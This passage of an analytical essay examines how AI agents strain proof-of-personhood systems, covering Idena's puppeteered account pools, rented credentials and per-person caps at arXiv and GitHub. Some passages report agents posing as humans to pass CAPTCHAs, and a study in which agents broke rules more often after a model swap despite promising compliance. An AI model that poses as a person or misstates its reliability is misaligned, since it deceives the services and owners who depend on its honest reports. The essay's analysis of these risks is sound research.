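- If the venue uses a CAPTCHA to keep software out of the queue, and her agent solves it or poses as a person, she may well break the act, even though she buys only two tickets. The venue could argue that the CAPTCHA maintains the order in which people buy.

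The last answer would be harder to predict if Marta solved the CAPTCHA herself and the agent did the rest, because a human would have passed the test but software would still have taken the place in the queue. Either way, obeying the two-ticket limit doesn't protect her if the agent jumps the queue.

### Agents that both sides could accept

The two positions conflict less over Marta's kettle than Amazon's lawsuit might suggest. Her agent could identify itself, use a delegation token to show that she had authorised the purchase, and count towards her limits. It would not take anyone's place in a queue, and people don't go to Amazon to talk to each other, so someone who wants to keep forums human has no reason to object. Anyone who sees the agent as her software would also get what they asked for. The shop could still cap the number of requests, ask her to confirm expensive orders, and close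 her account if the agent misbehaved.

Both sides could also accept a forum that lets only people post, as long as the rule is about who decides what to say. A member could then use dictation, translation or a screen reader, and could have an agent find and summarise threads, but couldn't have it invent an opinion and post it. Reddit's [App] label allows for useful software that isn't presented as a member. For scarce tickets and appointments, a draw with one entry per person would let people use agents without rewarding the fastest agent.

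The two sides would still disagree about whether a shop may refuse an agent that identifies itself and causes no trouble. Supporters of the shop say that any business may choose its partners. Supporters of the user reply that Amazon is only being asked to serve a customer it already has, not to take on a partner. This reply is stronger against a dominant shop than a small one, because customers who dislike a small shop's rules can easily go elsewhere.

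They also disagree about who should bear the burden of enforcement. A service with a humans-only rule has to find the people who break it, and Reddit's checks can't show whether a verified member wrote a particular comment. Stricter checks would catch more agents but also stop more people whose disability or equipment makes them look like software. Amazon's contract claims won't resolve that problem. A court may decide whether customers who accept a ban on agents have to obey it, but it can enforce the ban without deciding whether it is a good idea.

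## Does one credential still mean one person in control?

A humans-only forum has to work out who wrote each post. Supporters of counting people hope to avoid that work, but they still need each person to control the credential they enrolled for. If one party controls credentials that 500 other people obtained, a service can count 500 people correctly while dealing with a single participant. This is called puppeteering, and checks for invented people don't detect it because all 500 people are real.

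The most detailed evidence comes from Idena, a blockchain network that tried to give every human one account, one vote and one share of its rewards. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) covers the network from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Berman hold its token. Ohlhaver holds none and took no payment for the study, though she co-wrote *Decentralized Society*, which argues against relying on proof of personhood. The study uses public transactions, which readers can check.

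### Six puzzles in two minutes

Idena checked people with puzzles instead of passports or scans. Every one to three weeks, all members worldwide logged in at the same time and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed a set of pictures that told a story in one order and made no sense in another. According to Ohlhaver and colleagues, bots failed to get fake accounts through these tests throughout the period. Because everyone took the test at once, as Douceur's theory requires, one person could hardly take it for several accounts. A few very quick people may have managed two, or very rarely three.

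Idena also discouraged people from selling accounts. It locked up 20 per cent of each account's earnings as a stake. Anyone with the account's private key could withdraw the stake, which ended the account, so a buyer risked the seller keeping a copy of the key and doing this after the sale. The buyer also had to get the account through later ceremonies, because an account that repeatedly missed or failed them lost its status and its stake.

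These rules worked against sales, but operators found they could pay people for their time instead. Idena grew to more than 6,000 accounts in its first 18 months, and groups of accounts began sending their earnings to one address at the same moment. The money went on to currency exchanges and didn't come back. Modified copies of Idena's software also appeared, which let people take the test without seeing their private key. In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people, who were paid in local currency to take part in ceremonies or recruit others.

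An account earned only about $2 to $14 per period, and nobody outside the pools knows how much of that reached the person who solved the puzzles. Ohlhaver and colleagues put the median hourly wage at $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, and estimate that the work took about a quarter of an hour. At those wages, an operator could pay the solver 18 cents in Indonesia or 55 cents in Russia and keep the rest.

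### From hidden pools to a crisis

At first every Idena account had to run its own node, a program that stays online and helps run the network. In March 2021 Idena introduced delegation, which let many accounts share one operator's node. Members no longer had a technical reason to hand over their keys, and the pools became visible. But the operator decided how to divide the earnings and could close an account and take its stake. Each pool had one vote, however many accounts it contained.

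Delegation also made large pools much cheaper to run. If a node cost $1 per period, an operator with 500 accounts would have paid $500 before delegation and $1 after. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22 to 61 per cent of the network, while accounts outside any pool fell from 62 to 27 per cent.

Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts, and worked out who controlled them in stages:

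1. They looked for accounts that joined or left a pool at the same moment or one straight after another. Hundreds of independent people wouldn't do that, so somebody else probably had their keys.
2. They followed the money. Accounts passed on even what they had earned before joining, when the operator had done nothing for them, and operators usually sent the pool's earnings to an exchange. With small exceptions in two pools, all 31 showed both patterns.
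3. They treated pools that sent each other money as one entity, which reduced the 31 pools to 23 entities.

By May 2022 these 23 entities, less than 0.6 per cent of the separate entities on the network, controlled at least about 40 per cent of the accounts and about 48 per cent of the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19 per cent of the accounts. The true share may have been higher, because another 84 pools, with 21.5 per cent of the accounts, were too small for the study to examine.

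Operators sold their tokens as soon as they received them, which pushed down the price. Independent members talked of leaving, and there were so few separate nodes that a handful of operators might have been able to take over the network. Idena survived because each pool had only one vote. Accounts outside the pools were only 27 per cent of the total but had about 89 per cent of the votes, and their holders used those votes to replace equal rewards with rewards based on stakes. Controlling 40 per cent of the accounts therefore gave the operators money but very little of the voting power they would have had if every account had counted.

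There is strong evidence that operators held the keys, but it is harder to show that the participants were puppets, since some may have understood the arrangement and chosen it for convenience. Ohlhaver and colleagues infer that participants were puppets largely because their study found no advertisements for key-holding services, no lawsuits and no complaints from members about unpaid shares. Operators of pools with about 14 per cent of the accounts also admitted paying people to attend ceremonies, and one Egyptian operator posted a video that showed children taking part. But the study includes no survey of participants. The distinction matters less for a service that counts opinions than for the participants, because someone who knowingly sells a vote still lets another person cast it.

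### Humans who act like bots

Ohlhaver and colleagues distinguish two kinds of Sybil resistance. A system is Sybil-resistant *de jure* if it keeps out bots and matches each account to a human. It is Sybil-resistant *de facto* only if it also filters out humans who act like programmable bots because they lack the information or control to make their own choices. Idena largely achieved *de jure* resistance but failed to achieve *de facto* resistance.

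They found no sharp line between a puppet and a member who willingly relies on someone better informed. People often vote as their union or a relative suggests, and this isn't considered an attack. Their stricter definition of puppeteering therefore requires both that an outsider can use the account's key and that the account holder can't hold that outsider accountable.

AI agents make the second condition much more important. Suppose an AI company hosts Marta's 40 agents on its own servers and keeps the keys they use. An outsider then has access to her keys, as in Idena's pools. The company may do the same for a million other customers, whose agents all start work at nine o'clock. It would then show the signs that exposed Idena's operators, and would look like a huge puppeteer. But a record of transactions wouldn't show that Marta chose the agents, receives the books they buy, and can dismiss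 them.

### Marta's agent and a stranger's

Leo, an invented neighbour of Marta's, rents his credential to a marketing firm for $3 a month and sets his phone to answer any request for proof from the firm's agents. When a book-review site asks one of these agents for proof, Leo's phone supplies it along with his code for that site, just as Marta's phone does for her own agents. The site receives the same kind of message in both cases, and both messages are true because a verified person's secret did produce the code.

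Porcelli acknowledges that his design for European identity wallets can't tell a rented token from a delegated one. Any design that lets agents use proofs without the holder present has the same limitation. A delegation token wouldn't help much, because Leo would sign it himself and it would correctly show that he had authorised the agent. A token that also named the operator might help, if the site noticed that one marketing firm was acting for 500 reviewers. But the firm could avoid being noticed by running its agents through 500 ordinary customer accounts at an AI company.

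Idena's operators needed their accounts only to collect rewards between ceremonies. But someone controlling 500 accounts on a discussion forum used to need staff to write as 500 different people. With agents, the firm needs Leo only for his credential, because software can do everything else. Renting credentials gives the firm more accounts, and agents let it do more with each one. If a forum limits each person to 20 posts a day, 500 rented accounts can publish 10,000 posts a day without breaking the limit.

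Better privacy would also make this kind of study impossible to repeat. Ohlhaver and colleagues could find the pools because anyone can read Idena's transactions. Personhood credentials are designed to prevent services from linking a person's codes, and Porcelli notes that nobody could trace a rented token back to the person who rented it out. An operator who controlled 40 per cent of such a system might leave no record that outsiders could examine.

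### What the defences cost

Leo will rent out his credential if the payment exceeds the combined value of his time, the use he gives up and whatever he risks losing. A defence has to increase one of these three or reduce what the firm is willing to pay.

**Repeated checks** make it hard to sell a credential outright, because the buyer will need the seller's face or eye again for the next check. Ohlhaver and colleagues describe two methods that World has proposed, another visit to the Orb or a face check on the user's phone. World concedes in its white paper that it can't fully trust the phone's software or camera. Even a perfect check costs honest users more than it costs an operator. If it takes a quarter of an hour, an operator paying the Indonesian median wage spends 18 cents, while a user who earns $20 an hour loses $5 worth of time. Checking before every action would also catch Leo's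 arrangement, at least while he was asleep or at work, but Marta would then have to pass a check before everything her agents did.

**Stakes** deterred sales at Idena because a seller might keep the key and take the staked money. They were much less effective against an operator who created the key and never showed it to the participant, and after March 2021 an operator could take the stake without the key. Idena funded the stakes from the rewards it paid out. A system that pays no rewards would have to ask for a deposit, which would keep out poor people unless somebody lent them the money. Puppeteers would be willing to lend it.

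**Short expiry** stops a buyer from stockpiling old credentials. Porcelli's tokens stop working when the issuer changes its signing key, so the marketing firm would have to pay Leo again for each new batch, though no single payment would be larger. Frequent renewal also reduces privacy. If Leo collects tokens at 10:00 and someone spends one at 10:01, an issuer and a site that compare their records can make a good guess at whose token it was.

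**Revocation by the holder** helps someone who was tricked or threatened. It also lowers the price a credential can sell for, because the seller can take it back. Something similar happened at Idena, where one operator complained of theft after a participant apparently found the private key and left with both the stake and the pool's money. But people who have never seen their key don't know there is anything to revoke, and Leo won't revoke an arrangement that pays him. The issuer also needs a way to recognise a returning holder, so it must keep something to compare, such as a code derived from an iris. A thief who could fool that check could take over the credential.

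DiResta suggests tying an agent's authority to a particular device, so that the owner can revoke it if the device is lost. This makes it harder to copy a credential to a server abroad, but it wouldn't affect Leo, whose own phone is answering the requests. The firm could also buy him a cheap second phone to leave plugged in.

A holder's freedom to cheat the buyer discourages people from buying credentials, but hardware could remove that freedom. A secure chip could hold Leo's key and sign only what the firm wanted, letting him prove that he couldn't back out. Cryptographers have responded with "proofs of complete knowledge", which show that somebody has unrestricted use of a key, but Ohlhaver and colleagues point out that this may be the operator rather than the holder.

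Porcelli relies mainly on quotas. Whatever Leo rents out comes from his own allowance, and if each person may appear only once on a site, he and the firm can't both use the site. Leo loses something if he wants to review books there himself, but he gives up nothing if he has never heard of the site, as is probably true of most people and most websites.

Idena combined repeated checks, stakes and expiry, but a few operators still ended up controlling at least 40 per cent of its accounts. Because of these defences, an operator had to keep hundreds of people willing to turn up every few weeks, which is much harder than buying a list of passwords.

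### Nine million IDs and fifty-cent accounts

Later reports about proof-of-personhood projects often mix rented credentials with other failures. Humanity Protocol, a rival of World, verifies people by scanning their palms. In June 2025 its founder, Terence Kwok, said in a leaked call that users had created nine million "Human IDs" but that the number of verified people was approaching one million. He later confirmed that the number was just under a million, according to DL News' *Humanity Protocol token plummets*. DL News first described all the remaining IDs as bots, then corrected the article because some may belong to real people who never scanned a palm.

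Anyone could create an ID by linking a crypto wallet and social media accounts, and a planned giveaway of 1.2 billion tokens gave people a reason to create many. Members had to scan a palm to claim the exclusive rewards, so the eight million unverified IDs are mostly evidence that sign-up counts can be badly misleading, and are not evidence of who controls the one million verified IDs.

A year later, malware on a developer's computer exposed backups of seven private keys belonging to the company, not its members. Attackers used the keys to steal or create 447 million tokens, as Biometric Update's *Humanity Protocol key storage error, malware infection lead to massive token breach* reported. Humanity Protocol says the attackers' sales cut the token's price by about 89 per cent. There was no sign that the palm scans had failed, but the attackers didn't need a scan once they had the keys.

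The market in World accounts is closer to what happened at Idena. In 2023 Gizmodo repeated a report that buyers in China were paying as little as $30 for the iris data of people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere. The company behind World replied that the buyers were getting verified World IDs, not iris scans. Selling IDs instead of scans is better for the sellers' privacy but worse for anyone who uses World IDs to count people.

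In April 2026 the blockchain investigator ZachXBT reported verified accounts on sale from $0.50, according to Crypto News Navigator's *WLD Scams Are Spiking as Worldcoin Hits Twenty-Five Million Users*. EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project* also covered his accusation that the system had created a black market. The $0.50 price is only about twice what the Cambridge researchers found for an American phone verification in the year to July 2025. If the offers are genuine, an iris scan adds much less than one would expect to the price of a large set of fake accounts.

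But these are the lowest asking prices, and they don't show how many accounts changed hands or how long they kept working. The two prices may also be for different things, so they are poor evidence that the price fell by 98 per cent. A low price could mean that many people are willing to sell, or that buyers can't do much with an account. World hopes to make its IDs more useful, for example to banks, but *World launches World ID suite for banks* (Abrams, 2026) notes that the company didn't name a bank using its banking package when it launched the package in October 2026. If banks start to accept the IDs, buyers will have a reason to pay more.

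Job listings on RentAHuman, the site where agents hire people, give some idea of what buyers offer. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied 303 listings from February. Some offered these amounts:

| Task | Offer per worker |
|---|---|
| Register on a cryptocurrency exchange, including its identity check | $3 to $5 |
| Create Gmail and Google Voice accounts | $12 to $15 |
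| Provide a verified account on a financial platform | $150 |

One Gmail listing drew 87 applications and the financial one 35, so some people were willing to do this work. But fewer than 3 per cent of all places on offer were filled, and only about a third of the listings came through channels meant for software. The offers are therefore weak evidence of what a working credential costs, and even weaker evidence that the buyers are agents.

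Workers on the site would also find it hard to recognise a request to rent out their identity. The site labelled the requester as human on 300 of the 303 listings, including every listing that came through a software channel. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), a later audit of 779 tasks, mostly from the same site, found that 30.9 per cent asked for proof of identity. Many of those requests may be honest attempts to prevent fraud, but they get people used to showing their documents to strangers. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns of a market in which AI systems acquire "authenticity" from the most vulnerable people.

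How much the price matters depends on who may take part. Adding 1,000 responses to an open online poll would cost $500 at 50 cents per account, or $30,000 at $30 per account. If Marta's city accepts only credentials that it issued to its own residents, accounts from Cambodia are useless at any price. The buyer would need 1,000 willing residents, any of whom could tell a journalist.

### Where Idena may mislead

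Because Idena paid people just for verifying, an operator could turn any account into cash every few weeks without having to rig a poll or resell concert tickets. A European identity wallet pays its holder nothing, so there will be a market for renting it only where some service makes it valuable. That could greatly reduce puppeteering, or concentrate it on the votes and ticket sales where it does the most harm.

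Participants at Idena also had little to lose, since most probably used their account for nothing else and some didn't know they had one. Leo would be taking a bigger risk because he needs his credential for the forum, dating site and marketplace he uses, and any of them could ban his code for what the firm's agents did there. Idena also made large pools more profitable by allowing shared nodes, so such pools might not grow as fast in another system.

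Ohlhaver and colleagues expect the problem to be worse elsewhere. World also gives its members tokens, and it has discussed distributing a basic income paid for by AI, which would make each account worth far more than $14. The researchers also argue that open trade in accounts is a sign of weak protection, since puppeteering at Idena came after the network had made sales difficult. On that view, if World stops the fifty-cent sales, renting will replace them. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one network of fewer than 16,000 accounts.

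### How to measure control

To tell whether one credential still means one person in control, researchers would need to know the share of active credentials controlled by someone other than the holder, and how quickly the price of credentials rises as a buyer asks for more. Enrolment counts don't provide either number.

A service could estimate the share with a random audit. It would pick 1,000 active codes and ask each holder to join a live call, pass a check tied to that code, describe what the account had been doing, and switch off its agents for a day. Marta could do this easily. Leo would struggle to describe reviews he had never read, and the firm's agents might keep posting.

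Operators would coach their participants, so the researchers would have to measure how often coaching works. With the service's permission, they could rent some credentials themselves and coach the holders as well as they could. If the audit detected 60 per cent of these planted rentals and flagged 6 per cent of the whole sample, the true share would be about 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 per cent, provided that it rarely flagged honest users by mistake. With 1,000 codes, the 6 per cent could be off by about 1.5 percentage points either way by chance. People who ignored the invitation would have to be analysed separately, since some would have rented out their credentials and others would just be away.

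The same purchases would show the price of the tenth, hundredth and thousandth credential, and how many still worked a month later. Running both tests on one system that pays its members and one that doesn't would show how far Idena's result depended on the payments. If a few people also controlled a tenth of the credentials in the system that paid nothing, supporters of counting people could no longer blame the payments.

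## Does an equal limit per person still work?

Suppose the audit finds no rented credentials, and every code a service receives belongs to one person who controls it. Adler and colleagues expect such a service to handle the scale of AI activity by limiting how much each credential can do. Whether this works depends on how many people reached the limit before they had AI agents.

### Ten thousand people with a cap of 100

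A service with 10,000 users allows each of them 100 actions a day. They use 3 on average, so the service handles 30,000 actions a day and has hired enough staff for about that many. Then 2,000 of the users send agents that use the whole allowance:

2,000 × 100 + 8,000 × 3 = 224,000

The load is about 7.5 times what it was, and nobody has broken a rule.

The cap had always allowed a million actions a day in total. The service could offer that many because people didn't use most of them. People with agents now routinely use their full allowance. Each person who switches to an agent adds 97 actions a day, so 310 people, about 3 per cent of the users, are enough to double the load.

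The service could lower the cap, but some people post far more by hand than others. Say 200 of the 8,000 people without agents are enthusiasts who each make 60 posts a day, while the other 7,800 make about one and a half each.

| Daily cap | Posts by agents | Posts by enthusiasts | Posts by everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 224,000 |
| 30 | 60,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 78,000 |
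| 10 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 | 34,000 |

A cap of 10 posts per person nearly restores the old load, but it cuts each enthusiast from 60 posts to 10, and the enthusiasts may be the people who answer everyone else's questions. To exempt them, the service would have to distinguish their posts from an agent's.

A cap per person also doesn't limit how many people take part. In the formula T = k × r, *k* is now the number of verified people who act, which used to be small because acting took effort. If a city usually gets comments from 300 residents about a bus lane, and agents make it effortless for 10,000 to write once each, a limit of one comment per person won't block any of those comments.

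### Tickets, votes and paid computing

Caps work best for scarce goods. If a hall sells 1,000 tickets and allows two per person, at least 500 people will get tickets, however many agents they send. But agents change who asks for tickets. Perhaps 2,000 people used to care enough to enter the draw for a pair, so each had one chance in four. If agents enter their owners for anything they might enjoy, 8,000 people may enter, and a devoted fan's chance falls to one in sixteen. The cap still spreads the tickets evenly, but more go to people who are less keen to attend. A refundable deposit would discourage casual entries, but it would also deter poorer fans.

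A limit of one vote per person caps the number of votes and stops anyone from voting twice, but it still allows an agent to vote for someone who never considered the question. Imagine that 1,000 residents follow the bus lane dispute and vote 600 to 400 against the lane. Another 4,000 have agents that answer every city poll by guessing their owners' views, and these agents vote 2,200 to 1,800 in favour. The lane then wins by 2,600 to 2,400. Each vote counted for a different real resident, but the outcome depended on people who may not know about the poll.

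One could defend this result because agents that know their owners well might give the city a fairer picture than a thousand keen residents, who aren't a representative sample. But that depends on how well the agents guess their owners' views, and agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes, as with the book reviews. The city could test the guesses by asking a few hundred of the owners what they think.

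Paid computing is the easiest case, because the provider can base the cap on its costs. For example, a provider might charge $10 a month for a plan and spend 5 cents on each request. A subscriber who makes 3 requests a day would cost it $4.50 a month, and one whose agent makes 100 a day would cost it $150. The provider can avoid a loss by including at most 200 requests a month and charging for the rest.

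The remaining case is open queues, such as job applications, public comments, code contributions and papers. Anyone eligible may send something, and somebody has to read it. These queues have no fixed stock to share out, and a limit of one item per person is often too low. Senders use the reader's scarce time without paying for it.

### Twice as many job applications

Job seekers sent an average of 45 applications a month in May 2025, up from 22 in 2024, according to the employment platform Simplify (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*). The recruiting software company Ashby found that recruiters process about 291 applications per hire, compared with roughly 100 in early 2021 (Walker, 2026, *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*). LinkedIn says the number of US applicants per open role has doubled since spring 2022,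 according to HR Dive.

LinkedIn's own totals are less consistent. In June 2025, *Job Seekers* (Jackson, 2025) reported 11,000 applications a minute, up 45 per cent in a year. Four months later, a company representative gave a figure of nearly 9,500 a minute and the same rate of growth, according to *Recruiters are ‘drinking through a fire hose’ of job applications, experts say* (Caldwell, 2025). LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, has since put the increase at 30 per cent compared with before the pandemic. These figures may cover different groups of users and different periods, so the upward trend is more reliable than any single number.

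Slow hiring is also a cause, along with AI. Burleigh notes that the number of Americans hired each month is near a ten-year low, and people apply for more jobs when they keep failing to get one. A fall in hiring also raises the number of applications per hire even if nobody sends more. Still, nearly two-thirds of job seekers use AI for things like CVs, cover letters and interview practice, and Shapero describes real workers who use it to apply for many jobs at once. *Indeed CEO says the job market is stuck in a 'vicious cycle'* (Fore, 2026) reports that some other applications are fake. The totals therefore include applications from invented people as well as real ones.

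A cap set by each employer would do very little to reduce applications from real people, since most of them apply only once for each job. The number of applications is growing because the same people are applying to more employers. If 1,000 people compete for 100 jobs and each sends 22 applications, the average employer gets 220. If each sends 45, the average employer gets 450, and 100 people are hired either way. No applicant can safely cut back alone, because one who went back to 22 would have about half the chances of everyone else.

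Only a limit that covers many employers could stop this race, and a large job site could impose one. It would probably do little harm to applicants as a group, because they would all cut back together. But it could hurt the people who most need to apply widely, such as someone with an unusual career history who gets one interview per hundred applications.

### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

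The best before-and-after evidence comes from arXiv, a preprint server where researchers post papers before peer review. Its monthly submissions doubled over eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. Gault (2026) reported that computer science submissions grew sixfold.

From 1 October 2026, each person may submit at most two papers to arXiv per calendar month. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv hadn't needed a general rule before because there was an obvious "practical limit" to how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and the volunteer moderators restricted the few submitters who were far above it. With AI, arXiv no longer knows what a reasonable rate is. It calls the cap a stopgap while it works that out and improves its moderation tools.

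Rejected papers use up the allowance, and an author can't get a second allowance by switching subjects, as theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed out on Mastodon. A separate limit of three active submissions at a time has applied since 2024.

Most of the authors who submit papers to arXiv are probably real people. Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established author. Before that, an academic email address was enough. Boboris also attributes the pressure on such archives to more submissions per author. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a fairly small share of authors who submit many weak papers. Some of these are "salami" papers, which split one study into several articles.

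In October, the first month of the cap, arXiv received 42,152 submissions, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4 per cent more than in September, compared with average monthly growth of about 2.8 per cent over the previous two years. One month can't show whether the cap failed, since there might have been even more submissions without it. But if everybody kept to two papers, at least 21,076 people submitted something, and with that many submitters, a limit per person is a weak control on the total.

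The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) predicted another way around the cap. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting. Five colleagues who write everything together can submit ten papers a month. None of them needs a false name, and proving that they are five different people wouldn't reduce the number of papers they can submit.

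The total number of papers may be the wrong measure. If the cap mostly stopped authors who sent ten poor papers each, moderators could have less work that month even with more papers overall. arXiv could check this by comparing how long papers wait or how many support tickets they cause. September's submissions caused almost 9,000 tickets, about 22 for every 100 papers.

Limiting the number of submissions also doesn't make authors read what they submit. The Next Web described a study that found at least one invented reference in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. An author can submit two such papers a month and stay within the cap. arXiv has a separate penalty for these cases, a one-year suspension. According to CERN Courier (2026), it can be triggered by errors such as citations to papers that don't exist or a leftover AI-generated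 instruction to fill in the real numbers. This penalty doesn't affect careful authors, however many papers they write.

SocArXiv, a smaller server for social science, limited submissions by subject instead of by person. In November 2025 it stopped taking most papers on AI for about three months. Its director, Cohen (2026), explained that this gave moderators a rest and time to write a policy. People can't get around a pause like this by taking turns submitting, but it also turns away those who have only ever sent one paper.

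### Three open pull requests at a time

The software site GitHub says developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and now merge more than 90 million a month. IT Brief UK reported that the number had nearly doubled in a year, so much of the rise is recent. Merged requests are those that somebody accepted, and many come from a project's own team, so the figures show how much more code people produce with AI, but not how much unwanted code volunteers have to read. GitHub believes that most contributors mean well, and that even well-meant work can pile up faster than one volunteer can answer it.

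Unlike arXiv's monthly allowance, GitHub's cap limits how many requests an outsider may have open at once, including those opened by their agents. The permitted rate therefore depends on how fast the project reviews requests. If a project allows three and takes six days to deal with each, one person can submit at most one every two days on average. If reviews slow to twelve days, that maximum halves without anyone changing a setting. A contributor with 30 changes ready has to choose which three to submit first. Drafts don't count toward the cap, so agents can keep preparing work while they wait.

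Maintainers who use the limit sound pleased with it. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an open-source agent project, told GitHub that it "helped us want to review pull requests again". Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, said his project had long struggled with enthusiasts who sent many nearly identical requests, and that AI made this worse. However, GitHub chose these comments for its own announcement and gave no figures on how the queues had changed.

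The cap has the same gap as a limit set by one employer. GitHub concedes that the cap doesn't stop someone from opening a pull request in each of several hundred projects. In August, GitHub let organisations apply one rule to all their projects (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). It is also considering controls that would apply to a contributor across the whole site.

### Public comments, with little to count

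There is much less evidence about public comments. DiResta says agents can now file them, but she doesn't estimate how many they have filed. Her example of AI-written comments at scale comes from social media, where Meta acted against the Israeli company STOIC for running accounts that posed as Canadian locals, students and African Americans. Those people didn't exist, and the 2017 flood of comments on internet regulation was also largely fake, so neither case shows how many real residents would let an agent comment for them.

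An official who reads comments for new facts could handle 10,000 fairly easily if most repeat the same six points, because software can group them. It would be harder if agents gave each comment its own details, such as a particular junction or a child's walk to school, because somebody would have to check whether each one was true.

### Who gains from an equal cap?

Supporters of equal caps argue that readers have limited time. Dietterich says that authors who flood arXiv take up a "disproportionate fraction of the moderators' time", which can leave other people's papers waiting for days or weeks. Without a cap, that time goes to whoever can produce the most, which increasingly means whoever can pay for the most agents. An equal cap gives someone who runs 40 agents no more of that time than someone who runs one.

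This argument is strong only when the cap is low. In the example with 10,000 users, everybody had the same cap of 100, but the share of activity from the 2,000 people with agents rose from 20 per cent to 89 per cent. Under a cap of 10, they would still account for 59 per cent. An equal cap limits how much activity money can buy, but it doesn't give people without agents an equal share.

Opponents say such caps waste much of the benefit of agents. A researcher who used to finish one sound paper a month and now finishes four has to hold two back, while someone else can submit two worthless ones. Some of arXiv's most prolific authors told Times Higher Education that there are good explanations for their output. arXiv allows AI as a tool and accepts that the right number of papers is now open to debate. Opponents see the real problem as writing having become faster while reviewing hasn't, and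 they would use AI for reviewing as well.

Computing capacity can grow quickly. In June 2026, extra traffic slowed the interface that software uses to read arXiv's records. The staff limited the new traffic (Maltzan 2026, *Rate limit issue*) and added capacity within days. But arXiv's expert moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees, and arXiv can't double their number in a week.

Hiring shows what happens when the readers do adopt AI. In a 2025 survey by the staffing company Insight Global, about 99 per cent of hiring managers said they used it somewhere in the process. In other surveys that Walker cites, 49 per cent said it had improved the quality of candidates, but only 21 per cent of recruiters were very confident that their systems weren't rejecting qualified people. Filling a job takes almost 25 per cent longer than before the pandemic. AI may not have caused the delay, but it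 hasn't removed it. Shapero says applicants now look alike because they use the same tools to guess what employers want, and reading faster doesn't help much in choosing among 300 similar applications. Faster screening may also attract more applications, because people who expect a machine to reject most of their applications have a reason to send more.

AI review is more promising where a machine can check the work itself instead of its description. It can run the tests on a pull request or look up every reference in a paper, and no human has to read the submissions that fail. It's less help in deciding whether a project needs a feature, or whether a correct paper is worth reading. A service can raise its cap a long way without overloading its reviewers if automated checks remove nine submissions in ten, but not if they remove only one in ten.

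A service that can count people could also use a gentler method than a fixed cap, handling everyone's first item, then everyone's second, and so on until the day's capacity runs out. Network engineers use a similar method, called fair queueing, to share a connection. With room for 30,000 posts a day, the service in the example could handle everything from its 7,800 light users and about eight posts each from the agents' owners and the enthusiasts. On a quiet day it wouldn't have to refuse anybody. Dietterich's authors with one good paper would no longer wait behind somebody else's tenth paper. But the enthusiasts would do slightly worse than under a cap of 10.

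Helping them requires deliberately treating people unequally. GitHub already lets projects exempt contributors they trust from the limit, and it plans to exempt people automatically based on evidence such as an earlier merged pull request or the age of their account. Contributors who do good work could then submit more of it, with or without agents, and the limit would mainly affect newcomers.

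## Does a reputation belong to the person, the account or the agent?

A reputation score helps others predict future behavior and gives its holder something to lose. When GitHub exempts a contributor whose earlier code was good, it assumes that similar judgment will go into the next change. A seller with ten years of good reviews who cheats one buyer risks losing years of future sales.

A reputation gives a person something to lose and helps others judge the quality of their work. One record could do both while one person did all the work. Suppose Marta has graded second-hand books by hand for ten years and now lets an agent grade them from photographs. She has as much to lose as before, but her existing reviews are of her own grading, not the agent's.

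### The same account with a different model

The record can also go out of date without any decision by Marta, because the company that hosts her agent may replace the AI model overnight. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, measured the effect of such a change. They gave three models the same written persona of a rule-abiding office assistant and the same invented memories of resisting pressure. Each model then had to choose between following a rule and giving in to someone who pushed back.

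Gemma followed the rules 97.1 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 94.5 and GLM 93.8. Swapping Gemma for either of the others made a statistically detectable difference, though only barely for DeepSeek. Replacing Gemma with GLM more than doubled the rate of broken rules, from 2.9 to 6.2 per cent. All three models promised strong compliance in every run when asked beforehand, so a marketplace could not tell whether an agent is still reliable by asking it. The test covered only 96 multiple-choice scenarios, and real work could produce larger or smaller differences.

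Memories can change an agent too. In a small experiment, *Layered Mutability* (2026) changed an agent's description of itself from cautious to decisive, let it store memories, and then restored the cautious description. The agent kept its memories and stayed more decisive than it had been at the start.

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) distinguishes authorised continuity from consistent behaviour. Signatures could show a marketplace that this is still the agent Marta authorised, with its memory and code intact, but a reputation score is useful only if the agent also behaves as it did before.

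### When a good record is worth cashing in

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model the other function, having something to lose. In their model, an agent's average rating and the depth of its record determine *v*, the value of the business that customers entrust to it. An honest agent earns a fee, *f*, on each pound of that business. A cheat takes a larger share, θ, once, and then pays a cost κ to start again with a poor record or none. Cheating pays if

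θv − κ + (future value of starting again) > fv − (cost of good work) + (future value of the good record).

Suppose customers entrust an agent with £1,000 at a time, and it can either earn a 10 per cent fee or steal 80 per cent of the money. Stealing brings in £800 now instead of the £100 fee. If good work and restarting cost nothing, the old record must be worth at least £700 more than a new one to keep the agent honest. The difference is probably smaller than that if a replacement can build an equally good record in a few weeks.

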